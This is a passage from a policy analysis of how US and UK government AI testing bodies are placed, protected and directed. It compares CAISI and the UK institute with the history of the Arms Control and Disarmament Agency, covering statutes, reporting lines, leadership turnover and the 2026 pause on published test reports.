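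Even a clear statutory duty needs somebody to enforce it. Legislation that Young and Cantwell sponsored in 2020 created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported in February 2026 that the panel had not met in public since Trump took office 13 months earlier, although the law had not been repealed. The senators' new bill on the center even drew on ideas from the panel's reports. Courts rarely intervene when an administration neglects such a body, because an outsider has to show a particular injury to sue.

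Congress can enforce duties in other ways, by holding hearings, asking for documents or withholding money. H.R. 9363 would help a little by requiring the secretary to report each year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. But this protection depends on members of Congress caring enough to read the report.

The bill's most surprising provision is a sunset clause that would terminate the section establishing the center five years after enactment. This reverses an advantage ACDA had. Opponents of ACDA had to persuade Congress to act to abolish it, and for years Congress didn't. Under the sunset clause, the center's supporters would have to get a new law passed to preserve its statutory basis, possibly at a time when AI has dropped out of the news. If the bill had become law in December 2026, that basis would have ended in December 2031, a few months into the last year for which the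 bill authorizes money.

The center wouldn't necessarily close then, because the Commerce Department could keep it running as an executive creation, as it does now. But opponents could reasonably say that Congress had let the law lapse, which would leave the center in a weaker position than if it had never had a statute. On the other hand, a sunset forces Congress to review the center's work, which may be sensible when nobody knows what AI testing will involve in 2031, and it can win over legislators who dislike creating permanent offices. It's still a strange choice if the purpose is the continuity Obernolte described in January.

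### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The center apparently still had no founding statute at the start of December 2026. On 17 September, Saxena reported that none of the House bills had reached the floor since leaving committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills into one that could get a vote in December. The Senate bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to a copy of its page on Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation.

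Codification itself has few open opponents. It has been slow partly because it has been tied to harder questions, above all whether federal law should override state law. Obernolte and Trahan put the rules for developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and might go ahead without Obernolte. A plan to recombine the bills would again tie codification, which nearly everybody supports, to the dispute over state laws.

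Congress can also create a new body through the annual defense bill with little notice, much as the 1998 omnibus act abolished ACDA. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades, so legislators attach unrelated measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. H.R. 9363 would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as part of a defense bill.

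In 2026 this route was in doubt. The House passed its version of the bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, published on 17 November, called the bill's future uncertain. Other AI proposals were also competing for space in the bill. At the end of November, lawmakers were trying to add provisions from four AI-related bills named by Lau and colleagues, all concerning exports of AI chips and related technology.

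Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. That needn't hurt codification, since H.R. 9363 had two Democratic cosponsors alongside five Republicans, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and Democrats on the committee voted for it. But the Senate bill's history since 2024 suggests some caution about counting on broad support, because a bill can run out of time even if nobody opposes it.

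### The British institute and the promised AI bill

The UK institute has no founding statute either, though for a while it looked likely to get one. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said that legislation would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. The government kept postponing the bill through 2025, partly in favor of a broader one that would also cover copyright. Parliament has not passed such an act, and the institute remains a directorate of DSIT.

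British ministers of both parties have valued flexibility. The previous Conservative government argued in a March 2023 white paper that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to new technology. The institute's history gives this some support, since the government went from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in about seven months, and probably couldn't have done so if it had to pass an act first.

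Most of this argument is about regulating companies, however, and a founding statute for the institute needn't regulate anyone. A short act could set up the institute, state its purpose and leave its methods open, so ministers could still adapt the tests to new models. They would lose the freedom to change the institute's purpose or close it without asking Parliament, but that freedom is harder to defend on technical grounds.

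Under a 1932 convention, ministers should seek a specific act for a continuing function. This is another reason to legislate for the institute, and it becomes stronger each year the institute exists. But the convention is an understanding between the Treasury and a parliamentary committee, so no court would enforce it.

An act of Parliament would probably give the institute only limited protection. A British government with a majority can usually get its bills through the House of Commons, so the people who want to close a body normally have the votes to do it. In July 2010 a new government announced that it would stop funding the Sustainable Development Commission, an advisory body without a founding statute, and the commission closed about eight months later, in March 2011. In October 2010 the government also decided to abolish the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, which had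 a founding statute. Ministers first had to take a general law on public bodies through Parliament and then make an order under it, so the council lasted nearly three more years, until August 2013. As with ACDA, the law delayed the closure and gave people an opportunity to argue about it, but did not prevent it.

### Agencies insulated from the president

Lewis returned to the question in a 2004 article on how long insulated agencies last. He called agencies insulated if their design limits the president's control over them, for example by putting them outside the cabinet departments, giving them a board instead of a single head, or appointing their leaders for fixed terms. Among US agencies founded after 1946, he found that the insulated ones were more durable. He saw this as a problem for presidents, because the agencies they find hardest to manage are also the most likely to remain.

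It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the design. Congress tends to use statutes and fixed terms to insulate agencies that powerful members or interest groups care about, and those agencies would have defenders whatever their legal form. A body that few people would fight for may not last as long as the agencies in Lewis's data, even if Congress codifies it. But the events of 1993 suggest that legal form has some effect of its own, since the State Department wanted ACDA and couldn't simply take it over.

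ACDA was only partly insulated. It had a statute and sat outside the departments, but it had a single director whom the president could dismiss at will. It still lasted more than three times as long as the 12-year median that Carpenter and Lewis found. H.R. 9363 would give the American center less protection than ACDA had. The center would have a statutory basis for five years, but it would stay inside NIST, under a director appointed by the commerce secretary with no fixed term. One advantage is that the director would not need Senate confirmation, so no committee chairman could do to the center what Helms did to ACDA's nominations.

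## A separate agency or a unit inside a department

ACDA stood outside the departments, while both AI institutes work inside one. The difference matters most when the specialists on a risk disagree with the people who run the department. Whether anyone higher up hears about the disagreement depends on three things:

- The reporting line, meaning who can instruct, promote and dismiss the head of the body.
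- A seat at interagency meetings, where departments work out a common policy. A body has one if it sends its own representative and doesn't have to rely on its department's.
- The right to put a dissenting view to the head of government without a minister's permission.

Organizational independence is a matter of degree, because a body can have some elements of it without others. ACDA's director did much of the job under the secretary of state's direction, but had a seat at meetings and could go directly to the president.

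*The State Department and Arms Control* (Lind, 1989) describes how the meetings worked under Reagan. Officials met in interagency groups, such as the one on long-range missile talks. The State and Defense Departments often disagreed, and then the question went to a committee under the president's national security adviser. The president settled the most important questions in a more senior group. ACDA had members on the lower committees and chaired the group on missile defense and space. Its director was by law an adviser to the National Security Council.

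A unit inside a department usually enters this process after the department has chosen its position. Its experts may attend the meetings, but they speak for their secretary. If the department rejected their advice, the president may never learn that they disagreed.

### The arguments for and against separation

On ACDA's last day, Holum said that several studies since the late 1980s had found that independent advocacy was the main reason to have the agency. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Absorption of ACDA Into State Department* (1999) quotes his argument that ACDA's views were too important to be "muffled or compromised down within a single department". The argument assumes that a secretary of state, even one who takes weapons seriously, will often put good relations with friendly governments first, as Kennedy had expected. A president may want to make that trade-off personally, and can do so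 only if both views reach the White House.

Separation also affects who attends the lower-level meetings where policy starts to take shape. In *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* (2013), Holum wrote that access to the president was also a way to get arms control staff into those meetings. An official organizing a meeting has less reason to leave out an agency whose director can complain to the president.

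The main argument against separation is that other departments can ignore a small agency. According to Lind, the State Department had a huge staff, useful foreign contacts and the prestige of the secretary. ACDA had fewer than 200 permanent employees and an often obscure director, and its offices were in the State Department's building. Most of its directors survived policy disputes by siding with the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A right of appeal is of little use to a director who expects to lose and will soon need the secretary's help.

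In *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Tierney (1995) objected in principle to giving an agency the job of promoting arms control as the preferred way to protect the country, because he considered it only one of several. He had a point, because an agency that exists to promote one policy will tend to recommend it even when another would work better. The objection applies less to an institute that tests AI models, since its main product is a measurement, but its staff also have some interest in finding dangers that justify more testing.

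### ACDA's influence and how it declined

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good example of what a separate agency can do. In the mid-1960s, many State Department officials favored a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries. The Soviet Union refused to accept a treaty that allowed such a fleet, because the fleet would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. ACDA's director, William Foster, pressed for the treaty anyway, and President Johnson eventually gave up the fleet. If ACDA had been a State Department bureau, the secretary could have decided in favor of the fleet before the disagreement reached Johnson. ACDA was not solely responsible for the outcome, however, since several European allies were also unenthusiastic about the fleet.

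By the 1980s the job of ACDA's director had shrunk in practice, though the law still made the director the government's principal adviser on arms control. Paul Nitze, the secretary of state's own arms control adviser, had an office near the secretary's. He also chaired the group of American experts who met their Soviet counterparts around the summits, including Reykjavik in 1986, and ACDA's director was an ordinary member of that group.

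*The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, published in December 1992 by the Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, traced the agency's decline back 14 years. By then, most arms control ambassadors worked for the State Department, which was also taking over the coordination of support for American negotiators. ACDA had lost experienced staff and was having trouble filling its top jobs. Foreign governments had noticed and were increasingly taking important business elsewhere.

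The State Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion the same month. Tierney quotes the finding that ACDA "has lost ground to other agencies in recent years". The hundreds of experts interviewed did not agree on whether the government needed a separate arms control agency. The inspector general nevertheless recommended revitalizing ACDA and focusing it on highly technical work, such as dismantling the former Soviet arsenal.

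These observers agreed on ACDA's problems but disagreed about what to do. The Stimson Center warned against abolition because the other departments had weak records on stopping the spread of weapons and carrying out treaties, which it expected to be the main tasks after the Cold War. Tierney, who had worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993, used much the same evidence to argue for closing it. He pointed out that the Reagan and Bush administrations had negotiated several major treaties on nuclear and conventional forces. ACDA was weak in those years, so a president who wants a treaty can evidently get one without a strong separate agency.

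ACDA still did well in slow, technical negotiations among many countries, which suggests that a separate agency helps with that kind of work. The Stimson Center doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been ready to sign without ACDA's prodding, technical expertise and institutional memory. ACDA had also led the design of better safeguards for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had lost most ground in the most prominent part of arms control, the nuclear talks with Moscow, which presidents and secretaries of state increasingly handled themselves.

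Even ACDA's critics saw some value in having people work on arms control outside the departments. In 1989 Lind, also writing for the Heritage Foundation, wanted to transfer arms control work from one of the State Department's bureaus to ACDA, to reduce the department's influence. Tierney proposed replacing ACDA by moving most of its functions into the departments and creating two bipartisan commissions, one to report on treaty compliance and the other to work on nonproliferation. He wanted the commissions to be "free of the institutional biases and pressures" that executive agencies often face, which was close to ACDA's own argument for independence.

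### The under secretary's line to the president

When ACDA and the State Department negotiated their merger in the late 1990s, they left the reporting line of the new under secretary for arms control until last. State's negotiators were shocked by the idea that a subordinate might take a disagreement with the secretary to other departments, or even to the president. Holum raised the matter with Secretary Albright on the drive to a White House meeting, where they took opposite sides. On the way back, Albright told him it had worked well and they should go ahead.

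The agreement also made the under secretary a senior adviser to the president, free to disagree with the secretary at top-level meetings. But messages to the president had to pass through the secretary, who would therefore know about any attempt to appeal. Holum said attaching the treaty compliance reviews directly to the under secretary's office would protect the integrity of the reports.

The department operated under these rules for the last 20 months of Clinton's term. Holum, who held the post, gives no example of an under secretary using the channel to take a dispute to the president. By 2013 he thought the channel had "withered away". He cites a study by Leon Ratz at Harvard's Belfer Center, which found it "virtually impossible" for the top arms control official to give the president or the National Security Council a view that contradicted the secretary's.

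One reason was that George W. Bush's first under secretary, John Bolton, openly disdained formal arms control. Holum says that Bolton relied on people who shared his enthusiasm for enforcing nonproliferation and let other offices languish. The right to dissent belonged to Bolton, so it did not help staff who disagreed with him. ACDA would have had the same problem, because a president could appoint a director who opposed its mission, as Reagan did.

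The department later undid much of the structure beneath the under secretary. After the reorganization of 2005 and 2006 and later changes, the same assistant secretary often decided both whether to make an agreement and whether the United States could verify it. These jobs conflict because someone who wants to close a deal has a reason to be optimistic about detecting violations. The US AI institute has a similar conflict because it needs developers to volunteer their models and must also report those models' flaws.

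Holum's main example of the disadvantage is the agreement on nuclear cooperation that the United States negotiated with India between 2005 and 2007. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The State Department's nonproliferation experts argued that an exception for a friendly country would make it harder to enforce the treaty against others. But the department strongly favored the agreement as a way to improve relations with India, and the experts had no effective way to take their case further.

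He admits that the agreement would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway, but claims that a stronger dissent might have led to better terms, such as an Indian commitment to give up nuclear weapons eventually. It's doubtful that India would have agreed to that. Still, an independent voice is more likely to improve the terms of something the president wants than to reverse it.

Holum blamed the plan's failure on Bolton's hostility, the secretary of state's indifference and constant pressure from the department's managers. He thought it might have worked with more time to become routine. As the plan's designer, he had reason to think so, but the managers had objected to much of it from the beginning and reopened the argument once he and Albright had left. In 2013 he wrote that the plan "still exists in law, if not in life". The provision for a senior adviser had remained on paper after he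 and Albright left.

### The US institute and the decisions of 2026

The US institute has less independence than that under secretary had. Its head reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, and no law gives its head access to the president. NIST offers some protection of a different sort, because engineers and companies are used to treating it as a technical body. But a parent agency also influences what its units work on. If the center concentrated on standards, as Kratsios wanted, because they are NIST's strength, it might test dangerous models less.

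In 2026 the administration responded to AI models that could carry out cyberattacks by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reported that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in these decisions. Officials briefed its head, Chris Fall, on what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline.

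CAISI had little say in the formal decision to block the Anthropic models, even though its parent, the Commerce Department, made that decision. Politico named seven people who took part in the administration's first discussions about Mythos. Two were Commerce officials, Lutnick and the under secretary responsible for export controls. The others were the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and three White House aides. Fall wasn't on the list, though he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

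CAISI's results may have mattered in ways outsiders couldn't see, since officials can use a technical briefing without crediting it. But Transformer also describes Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressing the Commerce Department to help reopen access to the models, while others pushed for terms friendlier to industry. A test report can influence a dispute among people with direct access to the president only if a powerful official uses it to make their case.

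On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that gave the leading role in reviewing such models to other agencies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access. The NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, according to A&O Shearman. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists NIST among the agencies with tasks under the order, so CAISI's parent kept a supporting role.

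Some officials complained that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story, describes the order as a win for Cairncross and Bessent. A national security memo published the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. OpenAI took CAISI's side and asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's support doesn't prove that CAISI was an effective check, because a company might well prefer testers it already knows to security agencies that could delay its products.

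CAISI lost influence while concern about dangerous models was rising. ACDA similarly lost influence in the 1980s, when more senior officials took over the nuclear talks. A small body can lose its role because others come to see its subject as too important to leave to it. ACDA's separation from the departments didn't prevent this, but CAISI had neither a seat nor a right of appeal with which to resist.

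### Closer to the White House

The White House became directly involved in running the center in the spring of 2026. CNA, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to manage it jointly with him. It also reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration made AI decisions.

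In November, the Associated Press described informal reporting to a White House office. That arrangement may have been a later stage of this plan or a smaller version of it. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Critics worried that political officials might alter or suppress findings that were awkward for the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security issue that called for secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this drew attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. He also thought officials should explain such important decisions in public.

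Others told the AP that moving closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. The events of the spring partly support this view. CAISI's tests had little effect on the decisions about Mythos, in part because its head was so far removed from the people making them. Staff who worked for Kratsios would at least have more direct access to those people.

Both could be right, because a shorter reporting line can improve access while making dissent harder. The center's staff would be more likely to get into the meeting, but they would work for White House officials who might prefer a different finding. The informality of the arrangement makes this worse, because an instruction given in conversation may leave no record of who changed a report or stopped a test, while a formal transfer leaves documents that Congress can request.

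White House access also depends heavily on individuals. Less than six weeks after CNA's report, Cairncross was being replaced. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported in November that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, would succeed him. It also named Stephen Miller as the new White House chief of staff. Anyone at the center who had spent the year gaining Cairncross's confidence would have to start over with his successor.

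Holum was skeptical of relying on White House advisers. Eisenhower had brought Harold Stassen, a former governor, into the White House to lead disarmament work, and Obama appointed Gary Samore to coordinate policy on weapons of mass destruction. Holum respected Samore but thought that a single official or small office "simply cannot reach into a cabinet department and direct its staff and budget". He also argued that presidents have too many advisers to give any one of them enough time. The American AI center has a related problem, because White House officials may direct its work while the Commerce Department still controls its money.

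### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created another center of authority on 4 October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force is a federal task force that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. According to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead*, it reports directly to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its four leaders are:

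- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.
- Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the War Department, as the administration calls the Defense Department.
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

None of them comes from the Commerce Department. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Michael was to build a system for companies to warn the government about hacks and other failures. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

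These are close to the subjects the center already works on. The task force will need technical evidence, and its four leaders all have other demanding jobs, so it might rely on the center's testers. The center could then gain influence without changing its place in the government. But the task force could also get its evidence from the intelligence agencies or the companies themselves. Unlike the center, it has direct access to the president, but the president created it and can dissolve it just as quickly. Its members' other jobs also make it a poor substitute for a permanent staff who work on AI risks full time.

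### The UK institute inside DSIT

The UK institute is a directorate of DSIT, so it is formally no more independent than its American counterpart. Its director answers to the department's senior officials and ultimately to the technology secretary, who represents the institute in cabinet. The institute has no legal right to take a disagreement to the prime minister.

In practice the institute has had good access to the prime minister's office. Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the taskforce that became the institute, reported directly to the prime minister as well as the technology secretary. By July 2026, according to Transformer, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. This resembles the arrangement Holum negotiated for the under secretary in 1999, in which one person held a post inside a department and also advised the head of government.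 Leung can explain the technical staff's findings to the prime minister without waiting for DSIT to pass them on.

The institute also has close ties to the security services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organizations defend against cyberattacks and is part of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director. To test the hacking abilities of AI models, the institute needs to know what real attackers can do, and people with this background are well placed to find out. They are also used to working in secret, so they may give publication a lower priority.

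Transformer judged that the UK institute appeared to have more influence across government than CAISI, and that its findings fed into regulation, but gave no example of a ministerial decision that the institute had changed. The evidence of influence on companies is firmer. The documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. However, the UK institute is much larger, which could account for much of the difference.

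A unit inside a department can do well when the head of government takes an interest in it and its staff are well connected. No law guarantees either condition. A new prime minister could choose an adviser from outside the institute, which would then have to rely on the usual reporting line through DSIT.

### Proposals to move the US institute

American legislators have discussed several other places for the center, and one bill would leave it where it is but give much of its most important work to the NSA.

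| Proposal | Where the center would be | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | NIST | Commerce could study moving it |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Elsewhere in the Commerce Department | It would license private auditors of AI companies |
| Ideas among some House members | The Department of Energy, War or State | Not settled |
| American AI Security Act | No move | The NSA would review models before release |

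H.R. 9363 would commit the government to very little. Under the House Science Committee's substitute text, the commerce secretary "may conduct" a study of a transfer, so the head of the department that might have to reorganize would decide whether to study it. According to Transformer, the study would consider moving the center to another Commerce office or making it a standalone agency within the department. Either change would give the center's director more direct access to the secretary, but the secretary would still have final authority.

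The Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI and given it new powers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have had to hire a licensed outside organization to check their safety procedures and report its audits to CAISI. This could have increased the center's influence more than the move, because companies that now volunteer for its tests would have had to deal with auditors it had licensed. But Transformer notes that the draft wouldn't have forced companies to follow the auditors' recommendations. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the commerce secretary would have appointed the center's director, so the center still wouldn't have been independent of the department.

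The case for moving the center out of Commerce is that the department exists to promote economic growth, while the center may find reasons to slow down a profitable product. Among the alternatives, the Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department knows about military uses of AI, and the State Department has experience with international agreements.

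Each of these departments also has interests that could conflict with the center's findings. The War Department wants powerful AI for its own use and might not welcome a finding that a system it plans to buy is unsafe. At the State Department, the center could face the same trouble as the nonproliferation experts who objected to the agreement with India. The Energy Department looks like the best fit for classified technical work, but it wants to work with AI companies and so could be reluctant to criticize them. A transfer would therefore change the kind of pressure the center faces but would not remove it.

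MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would instead require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30 if necessary. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, unless the government missed its deadline.

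The NSA would have far more leverage over companies than the center has ever had. It also has staff with security clearances, which Gottheimer says outside testers lack. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the center would lose its place as the government's main tester of unreleased models. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and does most of its work in secret, so the public might learn less from its reviews than it once learned from CAISI's reports. The center could end up like ACDA in the 1980s, keeping its formal duties while a more powerful organization handled the most important decisions.

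ACDA was outside the departments, but none of these plans would put the center there. In 2013 Holum suggested a compromise for arms control that might suit a small testing body better than full separation. A new agency would have its own relationship with Congress and protected funding, but another department would provide its administrative support. This would avoid the expense of running a full agency for a small staff. Its funding would have to be protected, because otherwise the supporting department could, in Holum's words, "starve it into submission".

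Transformer judged in July that CAISI wouldn't leave NIST any time soon, let alone the Commerce Department. The change of control in Congress in January 2027 could revive the idea of moving it, but committees have reasons to resist. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them. The House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, would also lose work if the center moved to the War or State Department, where other committees do most of the oversight.

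## Control over directors and published findings

A government can redirect a body without moving it, closing it or changing its founding document. It can replace the director, or leave the post empty so that nobody on the staff is senior enough to argue with other departments. It can also let the specialists keep working but decide which of their findings anyone else may read. Two presidents forced changes in ACDA's leadership in the decade or so after the missile agreements of 1972. The US institute went through all of these measures in about three months of 2026.

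### ACDA after the first missile agreements

In May 1972 President Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union. One limited missile defenses, and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who deeply distrusted Soviet intentions, objected that the freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States only 1,054. His comparison left out American advantages in bombers and in warheads per missile, but it was politically effective. Jackson blamed the negotiators, and the White House wanted his support for later agreements.

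Gerard Smith, who had led both ACDA and the talks, left in January 1973. Other senior officials left that year, including his deputy, Philip Farley, and Spurgeon Keeny, the assistant director for science and technology. Lieutenant General Royal Allison, who represented the military chiefs at the talks but didn't work for ACDA, lost his position too. The administration also cut the agency's budget by about a third.

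Nixon then divided Smith's job. U. Alexis Johnson, a career diplomat, took over the missile talks, and ACDA went without a confirmed director until Fred Iklé, a strategist from the RAND Corporation, took office that summer. Iklé was skeptical of the 1972 approach. The agency was still of some use under him, because he took the spread of nuclear weapons seriously and had it work on tighter controls over nuclear exports. But it had lost the lead in the negotiations that had made it important, even though the 1961 act still described the director's role as before.

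Jimmy Carter reversed much of this in 1977. He made Paul Warnke both director of ACDA and chief negotiator, and Keeny returned as deputy director. Warnke resigned in 1978, and the Stimson Center dated the start of the agency's long decline to about that time. A president who values such a body can evidently restore its role as quickly as another removed it, at least while some people who know the work are still willing to return.

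### The dismissal of Eugene Rostow

Eugene Rostow, Ronald Reagan's first ACDA director, was skeptical of arms control. He had helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against Carter's missile treaty. In the summer of 1982 Paul Nitze, who was negotiating over medium-range missiles in Europe, sketched a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Both governments rejected it, but Rostow thought it was worth pursuing. Meanwhile, conservative senators, including Jesse Helms, were blocking Rostow's choice of deputy, Robert Grey. Rostow resigned at Reagan's request on 12 January 1983.

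Reagan nominated Kenneth Adelman, a 36-year-old diplomat at the United Nations. At his hearings, Adelman told senators he had no view on several basic questions about nuclear weapons, and they confronted him with a newspaper interview that quoted him calling arms talks a sham. A memo also surfaced in which another negotiator, Edward Rowny, criticized ACDA officials whom Adelman might want to replace. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended against him, but the full Senate confirmed him on 14 April by 57 votes to 42, and he stayed until 1987.

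The 1961 act required the Senate's consent to appoint a director, so Reagan had to spend three months defending his choice in public. Senators could question Adelman under oath about his plans for the agency, and the hostile memo might never have come out otherwise. But Reagan still got the director he wanted, and he hadn't needed anyone's consent to remove Rostow. Confirmation makes it slower and more embarrassing to install an unsuitable director, but it doesn't protect a sitting director from removal.

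### The reports ACDA owed to Congress

ACDA did have one protection, which was that a new director couldn't simply end the reporting required by law. The 1961 act required an annual report to Congress on the agency's activities. From 1975, Congress also required departments asking for money for nuclear weapons or other large military programs to explain how the programs would affect arms control. ACDA advised on these arms control impact statements and came to draft many of them. In the 1980s Congress began to require annual reports from the president on whether the Soviet Union was keeping its agreements, and ACDA did much of the work on them.

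The reports continued under directors who disliked arms control treaties, so the reporting duties worked in a narrow sense. A congressional committee can easily notice a missing report. But the first impact statements, in 1976, were so thin that leading senators complained they didn't meet the law's requirements. An administration that wanted a new missile had little reason to tell Congress that the missile would make negotiations harder, and the statements seldom said so.

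The compliance reports did better because the Reagan administration was glad to write them. The first, in January 1984, listed seven Soviet violations or probable violations. It said a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia almost certainly broke the treaty on missile defenses, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that it did. Another charge, that Soviet underground tests had probably exceeded an agreed limit, looked much weaker, and many seismologists disputed it. Outsiders could check both claims because they were specific and dated.

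A duty to report therefore preserved a public record under skeptical directors, but that record was fullest where the facts suited the administration. The duty could also lapse in practice. The State Department took over the compliance reports after ACDA closed, and it published none between its 2005 and 2010 reports, although the law still required one every year.

### Three heads in four months

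The US institute has no founding statute, so its head does not need Senate confirmation or have to report regularly to Congress. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a year after her appointment. According to Insurance Journal (2025), her departure left the institute's direction under Trump unclear. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, but he was out of the job within days.

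Accounts differ on why Burns was dropped. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes no criticism of him. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still going through the hiring process. Transformer reports the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

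Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defense secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. The department could reasonably have objected that Burns would be in charge of testing his former employer's products, but it didn't. His employment there was public, and MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reported it from his LinkedIn profile.

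His replacement, Chris Fall, was an experienced science manager who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Fall resigned in July, after three months at the center.

A Commerce Department official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department had not said so in April, when its spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks".

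It hadn't done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press, and apparently still hadn't at the start of December. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so he can give the center only part of his time. An acting head can keep tests going and approve guidance, but he is in a weaker position to contest the suppression of a finding, particularly when colleagues expect someone else to take over soon. ACDA was in a similar situation in the first half of 1973, though it knew by the summer who its next director would be.

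### The agreements page and the publication halt

On 5 May 2026 the center announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presented this as an expansion of the center's work with leading laboratories. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force, but the center had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

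Six days later the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to the center's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* noted that the deletion didn't necessarily mean the program had ended. Nothing since suggests that it had, and a website reorganization would explain the redirect. Still, the public could no longer read the department's account of what the companies had agreed to.

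The June decision was more serious. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. The center was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

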